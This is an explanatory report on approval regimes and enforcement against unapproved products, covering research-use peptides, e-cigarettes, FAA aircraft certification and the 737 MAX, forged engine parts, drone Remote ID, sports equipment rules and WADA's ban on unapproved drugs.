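Labeling a product for research use gives its seller little legal protection. Under US law, a product's intended use determines whether it is a drug, and the FDA can judge that use from the seller's conduct as well as the label. In August 2026 the agency sent warning letters to five online sellers whose products were marked "not for veterinary or human use". Their websites offered dosing information, injection instructions and dose calculators, according to Mondaq's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Turns Up The Heat On GLP 1 Dupes* describes another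 round, in which five of seven letters went to companies that sold imitation GLP-1 drugs under the same kind of label.

Warning letters sometimes work. *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice* (Grabish, 2026) reports that a former pharmacist in California agreed to stop selling unapproved weight-loss injections online after the FDA warned him. Criminal cases have more serious consequences. In one, a chief executive who had combined "research use" marketing with fraud faced a felony conviction and a long prison sentence.

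State authorities have warned clinics and doctors. Ohio's pharmacy board advised in December 2025 that clinics and medical spas may not possess drugs labelled for research, even if the patient consents. Alabama's medical board told doctors in June 2026 that they may not give research-grade peptides to patients or recommend them. Doctors who disobey can lose their licences, a penalty that doesn't apply to anonymous websites.

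Meanwhile, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA and has used peptides himself, wanted pharmacies to be able to make them again. In April 2026 the FDA announced it was removing 12 peptides from the restricted category, according to Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026). But in June FDA scientists recommended against allowing any of the first seven up for review.

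The decision then went to an advisory panel. Earlier versions of the panel, made up mostly of university experts, had repeatedly voted against peptides. At least seven members of the new panel had ties to peptide businesses or clinics, according to HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026). In July the panel backed six of the seven peptides under review. The vote on BPC-157 was 8 to 6.

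On 28 October Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released a draft policy of enforcement discretion, meaning the government knows of a violation and chooses not to act. HHS does not intend to pursue pharmacies or doctors who make the six peptides under certain conditions. Most FDA scientific staff opposed the plan and had little part in writing it, according to PBS News' *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (2026). The policy broke with the FDA's past efforts to limit unproven peptides, stem-cell therapies and dietary supplements, all of which Kennedy has publicly endorsed.

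HHS argues that people are injecting black-market peptides anyway and would be safer with a product from a licensed pharmacy. The argument has some merit, and Gounder, who criticizes the policy, accepts that a pharmacy is better than a corner shop. The pharmacy must buy its ingredient from a registered manufacturer, with a certificate of test results, and must report serious side effects.

But the policy adds no test of the finished vial. In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from one Massachusetts compounder made 753 people ill and killed 64. The contamination happened at the pharmacy, after the ingredient had arrived. HHS also dismissed some of the FDA reviewers' worries because nobody had observed the harms. The reviewers had counted about 80 people who received BPC-157 across all human studies. In a group that size, there is about a 45 percent chance that a side effect affecting one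 user in 100 would never appear.

The policy may also create new users. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, pointed out that people promote these peptides for conditions that already have approved drugs, and he expects some patients to abandon those drugs. Whether current users will move from websites to pharmacies is unknown. The law itself has not changed. Research-use sales remain illegal, and state boards may take a harder line than HHS, according to National Law Review's *HHS Draws New Lines for Peptide Compounding* (2026). In late November, lawyers were still calling the policy a draft, including Harrison and Lewis in *Charting Limits Of HHS Enforcement Discretion On Peptides* (2026).

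### E-cigarettes

The FDA also regulates tobacco products, and a company needs its authorisation to sell an e-cigarette. E-cigarettes, unlike new medicines, were already on sale across the country when the agency began to require this. As of June 2024, about 6,000 e-cigarette products were on sale in the United States, and the FDA had still authorised only 41 of them, according to HealthDay's *Crackdown on Vapes Falling Short, Report Finds* (2026).

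That comparison counts products rather than sales, and a few popular brands could outsell thousands of obscure ones. The National Association of Convenience Stores estimates that unauthorised products make up 80 percent of the market, according to Tobacco Reporter's *NACS Urges Action Against Illicit Chinese Vapes* (2026). It gave that figure when it asked US trade officials to put pressure on China, where many of the products come from. The article doesn't explain how the association reached that figure, and the association has an interest in a high estimate because its members compete with shops that sell illegal vapes. Even if the true share were half as large, the approval system would be failing to control a large part of the market.

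HealthDay reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department took 88 enforcement actions over illegal e-cigarettes between 2022 and 2025, or about 22 a year. About 50 of them added online sellers to a list of unauthorised businesses, and another 20 were legal orders to stop violations. Yet most illegal vapes are sold over the counter, in places such as petrol stations and vape shops.

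Border seizures of e-cigarettes are small compared with the trade. The FDA and customs officers seized more than 6 million e-cigarettes in 2024 and 2025, including about 3 million, worth $76 million, in a single haul in 2024. Steven Xu, who studies e-cigarettes at the University of Waterloo, calculated that this haul equaled 4 percent of what China exported to the United States in one month. At that ratio, the two years of seizures amount to less than a tenth of one month's exports.

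Some experts would rather the government target the distributors who supply the shops. There are fewer distributors than shops, and stopping one would cut off many sellers. A federal task force has been working on enforcement since 2024. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule that it said would help it identify illegal foreign tobacco products, including e-cigarettes that appeal to young people.

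The FDA has also accepted that it will not act against every unapproved product. In May 2026 it published guidance on its enforcement priorities for unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches. Gounder likens this to the peptide policy because in both cases the FDA held back from enforcement without approving anything. The FDA wrote that its restraint "in no way has a bearing" on whether a product would eventually be authorised. Sellers may see little practical difference between non-enforcement and authorisation, at least until the priorities change.

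About 1.6 million American children still use e-cigarettes, and many unauthorised products come in fruit or candy flavours, which experts say attract younger users.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was supply widespread before enforcement? | Legal alternative | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label prescribing | Yes, and it is lawful | Approved uses, where a suitable drug exists | Companies that promote off-label uses |
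| Compounded weight-loss drugs | Yes, under the shortage exemption | The brand-name drugs, at higher prices | Pharmacies, telehealth companies and ingredient importers |
| Research-use peptides | Partly; the online trade grew after the 2023 restrictions | Approved drugs for many of the same conditions | Online sellers, prescribers and clinics |
| E-cigarettes | Yes, before the FDA required authorisation | 41 authorised products | Online sellers and importers |

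Widespread supply made enforcement harder, most clearly with e-cigarettes. With the weight-loss drugs, the government itself had allowed the trade to grow. By the time the shortage ended, compounders had millions of customers, as well as suppliers and a trade association ready to go to court.

A legal alternative helps only if people see it as a substitute. Patients could switch from compounded semaglutide to Wegovy, which has the same active ingredient, but many had chosen the copy because it was cheaper. It was still cheaper after the shortage ended, and people still wanted it. An approved drug for a muscle injury is unlikely to satisfy someone told by an influencer that BPC-157 works better, and 41 authorised vapes are a narrow choice for customers used to thousands. Allowing pharmacies to make peptides is an attempt to create a closer substitute, but it drops the requirement for evidence.

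The enforcement actions described here were all against those who made, imported, advertised, sold or prescribed the products, not against patients or vapers. They worked best against businesses that had something else to lose, such as a licence. Hims & Hers dropped its pill within days of a lawsuit and a referral to prosecutors, and the federally licensed compounders mostly stopped copying when the shortage ended. The licence may not fully explain why the compounders stopped, since the law also gives them less room than state-licensed pharmacies, which can cite the needs of an individual patient. Petrol stations that sell unauthorised vapes have had much less to fear, because there have been so few federal cases and most were against internet sellers.

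## How does aviation approve aircraft and police unapproved parts and drones?

The FDA's enforcement against copied weight-loss drugs worked best on businesses that could lose a licence, and nearly everyone in commercial aviation has one. The FAA approves an airliner's design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft, and licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics. *Certified Safe* names the FAA alongside the FDA as a regulator that uses approval successfully. The system makes it very hard to fly an unapproved airliner, but an approved one can still be dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

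### Permission to design, build and fly

An aircraft maker first needs a type certificate for its design. It briefs the FAA on the planned aircraft, learns which standards apply, and then must show that the design meets them. The FAA's page *How it Works* divides this process into seven phases, from the first briefing to the certificates. The type certificate covers a set of drawings and specifications. According to the textbook *Airworthiness*, it does not authorise anyone to operate an aircraft.

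A manufacturer also needs a production certificate to build copies of an approved design, and the FAA audits the factory's quality system before issuing one, as the FAA's *Production Certificates* explains. In November 2026, Boeing had a new 737 assembly line but still had to complete an FAA audit before starting deliveries, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

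Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the certificate confirms that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A maker with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without further proof, so this final check relies heavily on the earlier ones.

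Airlines and repair shops also need permission to operate, and authorities sometimes withdraw it. From 2007 to 2016, the European Union barred Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, from flying to its member states. In October 2019, the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop that had rebuilt a sensor later fitted to a Lion Air jet. The agency found that the shop had not kept proper records and could not show that it had adequate tools or trained staff. Both cases appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

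An aircraft may also need approval from a foreign authority. The FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest 737 MAX, on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The first customer was WestJet, a Canadian airline. In early December it was still waiting for approval from Canada's transport department, which expected to grant it within weeks, according to Johnsson and Slutsken's *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (2026).

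Airlines can also be stricter than the regulator. A software glitch held up the MAX 10 in September, and the FAA later decided Boeing did not have to fix it before certification. Some airlines had reportedly said they would refuse aircraft with that version of the software, according to Asianet Newsable's market-news article *FAA Clears Boeing's MAX 10 After Long Wait*.

### Changed designs, and inspectors on the maker's payroll

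A maker that changes an approved design does not have to start again. For a major change, it can apply for an amended or supplemental type certificate, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. As with medical devices cleared by similarity, small changes can accumulate over successive approvals. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 Boeing received an amended certificate for the MAX, the 12th derivative of that aircraft.

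The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), audited the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its 2021 report found that FAA guidance did not adequately deal with new technology in existing aircraft models, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

The FAA also relies on the makers' own staff to do much of the checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, it lets approved companies carry out certification work on its behalf. Boeing's ODA unit is made up of Boeing employees who represent the FAA and review data supplied by the company's other engineers.

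The main arguments for this arrangement are staffing and expertise. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* on the travel blog View from the Wing. With so few engineers, the agency could not repeat Boeing's analysis. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than any outsider.

A company engineer who delays a project on the FAA's behalf is delaying their own employer. A 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) did not ensure that its members were independent enough, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). FAA engineers in the office that oversees Boeing were also struggling to combine oversight with their own certification work.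 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure on ODA members or interference with them, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some critical situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when there was no need.

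During development, Boeing changed MCAS and significantly increased its power. It did not give the FAA certification documents on these changes, according to AIN's account of a June 2020 DOT OIG report. The report found that Boeing had failed to tell the agency about "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes, as quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The FAA therefore knew that MCAS existed but had a "significant misunderstanding" of it, according to DOT OIG's 2021 audit. The House committee found that pilots had no information about the software because their documents no longer mentioned it.

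On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

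The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive but allowed the MAX to keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. Authorities around the world then grounded the MAX, which did not return to service until November 2020.

The House committee blamed both Boeing's engineering and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it thought had grown too close to the company. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the nonpartisan DOT OIG described many of the same failures. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. DOT OIG largely agreed, finding that they had followed the established process. That process let a company make a safety-critical system much more powerful without requiring the regulator to review it again.

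Senate Commerce Committee staff, relying partly on whistleblowers, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA simulator test during the aircraft's recertification. The test was supposed to measure how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed.

### Stricter approval, and a panel that blew out anyway

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which lets the FAA impose larger penalties on makers that put undue pressure on ODA members.

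The FAA also reviewed later versions of the MAX more directly. It approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. The MAX 10 was the first commercial aircraft that the agency certified under the full 2020 law. Boeing originally expected it to enter service around 2020. The crashes disrupted the entire programme and engineers also found a fault in the engine anti-ice system, so stricter review does not explain the whole delay.

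Boeing had to give the MAX 10 an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which makes the aircraft less dependent on a single sensor. Congress wanted this and other safety improvements on every MAX, including versions the FAA had approved years before. According to an FAA notice to operators, the law bars the agency from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft that lack the improvements, starting one year after it approves the MAX 10. That date falls in October 2027. An authority that approves each copy of a product can require a design change without reopening every old approval.

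Approving each aircraft individually did not prevent the next accident. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. The FAA had taken over issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates from Boeing in 2019 and still issued one for every new aircraft. The Alaska aircraft was only months old, so it had passed the agency's final check. An inspector at the end of the line can easily miss a fault that occurred earlier in production and is hidden behind a cabin wall.

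The FAA responded by capping Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month and, according to Fortune (2025), sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The cap was the more serious penalty because it delayed income from aircraft Boeing had already sold. In June 2026, Boeing had 4,404 737s on order but not yet delivered, which is nearly eight years of work even at 47 a month.

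DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. In August 2023, months before the door plug failed, FAA officials were trying to restore Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. View from the Wing reports that DOT OIG found no objective criteria behind the attempt, and that for the 787, another Boeing jet, officials had relied on three inspections.

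The second attempt used better evidence. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) said production quality findings were comparable in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the whole job to Boeing. The experiment was sensible because it compared company and government inspectors on the same production lines. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching the results, and they may be less careful once the comparison ends. Comparable findings also do not rule out defects that both groups missed.

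The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, the stage at which the door plug fault occurred. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency had meanwhile raised its cap on 737 MAX production in steps to 47 a month. By October, Boeing's own factories were limiting production more than the cap was. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reported Boeing's chief executive as saying that the company was taking longer than expected to show that it could build 47 a month reliably.

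### Forged papers for engine parts

Unlike Boeing, sellers of unapproved parts try to avoid dealing with a regulator at all, and one British company succeeded for more than four years.

Approved engine parts come with an authorised release certificate, a document certifying that they are airworthy. Mechanics usually cannot tell by looking at a part who made it or how long it has been in use, so they rely on the certificate. Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reported that thousands of the parts were second-hand.

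Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, the company's director, ran the fraud from his home office in Surrey. He altered genuine certificates on his computer and forged shipping records so that the parts seemed to come straight from manufacturers such as Safran. He also invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on emails and documents.

An engineer at TAP, the Portuguese airline, exposed him, according to the trade magazine Airline Routes & Ground Services. In 2023 the airline asked Safran whether a part was authentic, and Safran recognised that the certificate was fake and alerted the authorities. British and European regulators published warnings on 4 August. The FAA followed almost seven weeks later, on 21 September, according to the Serious Fraud Office's case page, *AOG Technics Ltd*.

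The scheme lasted surprisingly long, given that a single phone call or email to the manufacturer was enough to end it. The price of the parts may help explain this. They sold for £6.9 million in total, or about £115 each, and a buyer has little reason to investigate the history of such a cheap part when it arrives with the right paperwork. AOG's customers also included parts suppliers and repair companies, so an airline could receive a part from a firm it had good reason to trust.

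After the warnings, the industry reacted much faster than buyers of grey-market peptides could. Airlines keep maintenance records that help them find suspect parts, and they had a strong reason to look because they risked losing their own permission to fly. They grounded aircraft in Britain and elsewhere. The Serious Fraud Office estimates the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts had sold for.

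Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. In February 2026 a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. The judge called his conduct a "more or less complete undermining" of the rules that protect passengers.

### Drones

An airliner needs an airport, a mechanic and an airline to operate, but someone who buys a drone online can fly it from the back garden straight away, without needing the cooperation of any licensed person who might refuse.

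To make drones identifiable, the FAA requires owners to register most of them, and drones that need registration generally need Remote ID as well. Recreational drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. During flight, Remote ID transmits by radio an identifying number, the drone's position, height and speed, and the location of the operator or the take-off point.

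An owner can comply by buying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a separate module to an older drone, or flying without Remote ID inside an area the FAA has recognised for that purpose. The rule took effect in September 2023, but owners who could not comply in time had until 16 March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

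Thirteen months after that extension ended, a large share of registered drones still had no Remote ID on record, according to FAA data published in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by the FAA-sponsored university research group ASSURE.

| Type of registration, April 2025 | Total | With Remote ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and other non-recreational (Part 107) | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
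| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to compliance. Some of the drones without Remote ID may never be flown, or may fly only in recognised areas, so more owners may be complying than it appears. But the table leaves out owners who never registered, and they are unlikely to be more careful about Remote ID than those who did.

Many owners may not know the rules. A lawyer who works on drone cases reported on his website, Rupprecht Law, that 4,612 of the roughly 7,500 registered aircraft he examined from four manufacturers, or 62 percent, appeared not to comply. He thinks large numbers of the operators are "clueless" about the requirement. His count is unofficial and small, so it is weak evidence about drones in general.

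In 2020, before Remote ID, a team at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University compared 271 drone flights in controlled airspace with the FAA's records. Nineteen, or 7 percent, had approval for that place and time, according to General Aviation News (2020). About a third of the drones flew above the legal height limit, and three went above 1,500 feet, where they could encounter ordinary aircraft.

The ASSURE study covered more than 5,000 flights near airports in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024. It again found drones above the usual 400-foot limit, and more flights in controlled airspace than approvals from the FAA's automated system could account for. Some operators may have had permission by another route, but others probably had none. The study's sensors detected only drones that broadcast Remote ID, and only within about ten miles. Because it missed pilots who left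 Remote ID off, the study probably overstates how well drone users follow the law.

DJI, whose drones dominated the sample, recently removed its geofencing, software that helped keep drones out of restricted areas. The ASSURE researchers expect more drones to stray into protected airspace as a result. DJI had been providing the FAA with some enforcement without charge, but as a private company it could stop at any time.

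After detecting a drone, police still have to find and identify its pilot. Most of the flights that ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes, so the pilot may leave before an officer arrives. Remote ID can lead the officer to the pilot, but it doesn't broadcast a name, and to get one police need access to the FAA's registration data.

In practice, few police agencies were ready to use Remote ID. *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the state, local and tribal police GAO asked knew little about the system or how it could help an investigation. The FAA had limited resources to support them. Police might also lack the equipment to receive the signal, according to GAO's summary of its findings. GAO recommended that the FAA do more to help, but even better-trained officers would have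 no signal to follow when a drone isn't broadcasting one.

The FAA is in a far weaker position with drones than it was with the 737 MAX. To ground that aircraft in 2019, authorities only had to reach the airlines that flew it, all of which needed official permission to stay in business. In April 2025, more than 520,000 drone registrations had no Remote ID, and many of them belonged to people who fly for fun.

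## How do sports bodies approve new equipment and substances, and catch unapproved use?

A swimmer who races in an unapproved suit breaks only the rules of the sport, whereas a drone owner who ignores the registration rules breaks the law. Sports federations can't stop a company from making a product or a shop from selling it, but they decide who may compete and which results count. This has been enough to make manufacturers submit swimsuits and running shoes for approval. Drugs are harder to control because officials can see a swimsuit but need laboratory tests to detect a drug, and the tests often miss it.

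### Swimsuits: 400 approvals, then a ban

In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a swimsuit it had designed with help from NASA. The full-body version was half polyurethane, a plastic. Swimmers set 108 world records that year, according to Scientific American's *Michael Phelps continues to pile up medals*. Manufacturers were soon selling suits made entirely of polyurethane, which critics said made swimmers faster by compressing the body and helping it float.

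FINA, the world swimming federation, at first dealt with the problem piece by piece. In March 2009 it barred swimmers from wearing more than one suit at a time. It was also preparing a list of approved suits, and nobody knew what would be legal until the list came out. U.S. Masters Swimming, which runs competitions for adults, could not tell its members whether they could wear the LZR suit at the national championships in May, according to its *Recent History of Tech Suit Press Releases, News & Rules*.

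FINA reviewed 348 swimsuits from 21 manufacturers. On 19 May 2009, after two days of tests and meetings, it approved 202 and refused 10, including some that swimmers had worn to set world records, according to The Himalayan Times' *FINA rules on swimsuits* (2009). The other 136 had to wait. Swimming World noticed that the first published list omitted three of the approved suits, all versions of the LZR, and reported the mistake in *FINA Posts Final Approved Swimwear List for 2009* (2009). On 22 June FINA approved 198 more suits, bringing the total to 400.

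National bodies enforced the list. USA Swimming allowed only listed suits and traditional ones at the competitions it sanctioned, according to Stratton's memo *Approved Swimwear*.

A month later, on 24 July, FINA reversed its position and banned full-body suits, just before the main races of the world championships in Rome, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. The ban did not apply in Rome, where swimmers set 43 world records. It took effect on 1 January 2010 and also covered polyurethane and neoprene, according to ABC News' *Full Body Swimsuit Now Banned for Professional Swimmers* (2010). Men's suits could reach only from the navel to the knee, and women's from the shoulders to the knee. FINA published a new list of approved suits that met these limits.

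The 2009 list failed because FINA had not decided what the approval was meant to protect. Its procedures covered things an inspector can check, such as a suit's material, thickness and shape, but no measurement of a suit can settle how much of a swimmer's speed should come from it. The May list even included the LZR, the suit that had started the argument, so a swimmer could follow every rule and still do what the critics objected to.

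The FDA had an easier task in this respect because Congress had told it to ask whether a drug was safe and whether it worked. The 2010 rules gave swimming a similar starting point, since they reflected a decision that suits should do less. The rules are crude, because a suit that ends just below the knee hardly differs from one that ends just above it, but anyone beside the pool can see whether a man's suit covers his chest. FINA continued to approve individual suits, and its list of approved suits became useful once there was a settled policy behind it.

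### Running shoes

World Athletics, the federation for track and field and road running, faced the same question ten years later. Nike's Vaporfly running shoe has a carbon-fibre plate in a thick sole. Runners wearing it took 31 of the 36 podium places in the six major marathons in 2019, according to Dezeen's *Nike avoids Vaporfly running-shoe ban ahead of Tokyo 2020 Olympics*. That figure can't show how much the shoe helped, because Nike also sponsored some of the best runners, who might have won in other shoes. One of them, Eliud Kipchoge, ran a marathon in under two hours that October in a Nike prototype with an even thicker sole and, reportedly, three plates.

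On 31 January 2020 World Athletics announced that soles could be no thicker than 40 mm and that shoes could contain no more than one rigid plate. From 30 April, athletes could compete only in shoes that had been on open sale for at least four months, according to LetsRun.com's *World Athletics Announces New Shoe Rules* (2020). The federation also gave itself the power to bar a suspicious shoe while studying it, according to German Road Races' *World Athletics modifies rules governing competition shoes for elite athletes*. Because a shoe can be barred during the study, any delay hurts the manufacturer.

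These rules barred Kipchoge's prototype but allowed the Vaporfly, and Nike still had time to adapt the prototype and sell it before the Tokyo Olympics. In July, World Athletics (2020) described its purpose as holding shoe technology at its current level. This aim was clearer than FINA's in May 2009. It was also convenient, because the federation did not have to ban shoes that many athletes already owned, but it does not justify choosing the level reached in early 2020.

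The July rules also changed the limits for track shoes, but results achieved in thicker shoes under the earlier limits remained valid. The federation set up a scheme through which elite runners without a sponsor could get new shoes. World Athletics' *Technical Rules amendment to Rule 5* (2020) let athletes immediately wear a new shoe that the federation had already confirmed as compliant, but generally required manufacturers to offer new road shoes through the scheme.

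World Athletics published the first list of approved shoes on 13 August. Any new shoe that an athlete wanted to wear in international competition now had to be assessed, according to its *List of approved competition shoes published* (2020).

Modified shoes needed their own rule because even a doctor's insert, though much less worrying than a second plate, turns an approved shoe into one that World Athletics has not examined. The federation let athletes customise an available shoe for appearance, or for medical reasons to suit their feet, as long as it still met the limits. Regulations that took effect in 2022 gave more detail on which changes are allowed.

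Manufacturers disliked losing the chance to try out prototypes in races. In December 2020, after requests from all the major shoe companies and an industry body, World Athletics agreed to let athletes compete in a "development shoe" for 12 months. Its chief executive, Jon Ridgeon, said companies had always used competition for the final testing of new shoes, according to The Star's *World Athletics approves amendment to development shoe rules* (2020).

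The allowance resembles the exemption that lets drug companies give experimental medicines to volunteers. In both cases, the product can't be tested properly unless some people use it before it goes on sale. But a runner in a prototype may beat someone who can't buy the same shoe, whereas a patient in a trial doesn't disadvantage other patients. World Athletics gave up part of its protection against this unfairness less than a year after requiring that shoes be on open sale.

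World Athletics' main penalty is to mark results as "uncertified", which makes them invalid. It does this to an athlete's result, and sometimes to the whole race, if a national federation or race organiser lets the athlete compete in shoes that break the rules. Organisers who want their times to count therefore have a reason to check shoes themselves, so World Athletics doesn't need to send an inspector to every race.

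Most of these rules don't affect ordinary runners. The 2022 regulations specify which competitions they cover, partly to exclude amateur club, school, college and even masters events, according to World Athletics' *New athletic shoe regulations approved by Council* (2021). A recreational runner can wear a shoe with a 50 mm sole in a local race, although an elite athlete could not wear it at a world championship. Shoe limits exist to keep competition fair, which matters much less in recreational running. A similar exemption would be hard to defend for a dangerous medicine, because it harms the people who take it whatever their athletic ability.

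### A ban on drugs that no authority has approved

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of prohibited substances and methods each year. To add a substance or method, WADA must normally find that it meets at least two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may harm the athlete's health, or it violates the "spirit of sport". WADA releases the list three months before it takes effect so that athletes have time to read it.

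Category S0 needs no such finding. It bans any drug that the rest of the list doesn't cover and that no government health authority currently approves for treating people. According to the 2026 list from WADA (2025), the ban covers drugs still in development, abandoned drugs, designer drugs and medicines approved only for animals. It applies during training as well as in competition.

S0 bans a new drug from the day it is invented, so its inventor doesn't get a head start while WADA learns of the drug and adds its name to the list. Nobody has to argue about whether the drug improves performance, according to *Non-approved substances*, from the anti-doping laboratory at the German Sport University Cologne. WADA can also ban an unnamed substance if its chemical structure or biological effect is similar to that of a listed one, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited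 List*.

S0 applies a strict form of approval regulation to athletes without requiring WADA to test anything, because it relies on the decisions of medicine regulators. Those regulators judge whether a drug is good for patients, which has little to do with fair competition. Under S0's wording, approval in a single country is enough to take a drug out of the category, even if every other country has refused it. WADA would then have to ban it under another category.

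S0 names the peptide BPC-157 as an example. The US health department's draft policy on peptide pharmacies doesn't approve the drug, so it doesn't lift the ban for athletes. From 1 January 2027, the examples will also include peptides in general, according to New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission.

Athletes are responsible for any prohibited substance found in their bodies, according to World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List*. Under this rule, called strict liability, an anti-doping body has to show that the substance was there, but not that the athlete meant to take it. Intent can still affect the length of the ban. Coaches, doctors and others around the athlete are liable too if they were complicit.

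In the Banbar case of the 1930s, American prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to cheat his customers, and they lost. An anti-doping authority that had to prove intent would probably lose many cases too, because almost any athlete can blame a mislabelled supplement. Some of them would be telling the truth. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, makes enforcement practical partly because authorities accept that they will sometimes punish people who were careless or unlucky.

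### What tests find and what athletes admit

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and reported 2,301 adverse findings (detections of something prohibited), a rate of 0.8 percent. SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases* gives the number of findings and also counts 2,005 sanctions that year. In 2024 laboratories analysed 297,965 samples, and the rate was almost unchanged at 0.78 percent, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Dopping 2024* (2025). Some countries had much higher rates. India's agency collected 7,113 samples, of which 260, or 3.7 percent, were positive.

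A low rate of positive tests could mean that few athletes use banned drugs or that the tests miss most of those who do. Test results alone can't show which is true, so researchers have asked athletes about their drug use in ways that protect them from the consequences of answering honestly.

The best-known attempt was at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues report in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* that interviewers approached 1,290 of the 1,841 registered athletes, and 1,203 agreed to take part. Each participant used a tablet and began by thinking of someone whose birthday they knew.

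If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell on a later day, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. The tablet recorded only "yes" or "no". Nobody else knew whose birthday the athlete had in mind, so a "yes" could not incriminate anyone.

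The researchers could still estimate the share of dopers across the whole group. About 67.1 percent of birthdays fall on the 11th or later, and about half of all people are born in the first half of the year. If λ is the share of all athletes who answered "yes", the estimated share who admit doping is

(λ − 0.329 × 0.5) / 0.671.

Among 1,000 athletes, for example, about 671 would get the doping question and 329 the birthday question. Roughly 165 of the 329 would say "yes" because of their birthday. If 457 athletes said "yes", the other 292 must have been admitting to doping, or about 44 percent of the 671 who got that question.

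The estimate for Daegu was 43.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39.4 to 47.9. Of the 440 athletes who gave samples for drug tests at the same championships, two tested positive. A second survey, at the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar, produced an estimate of 57.1 percent, while 3.6 percent of the athletes tested there were positive.

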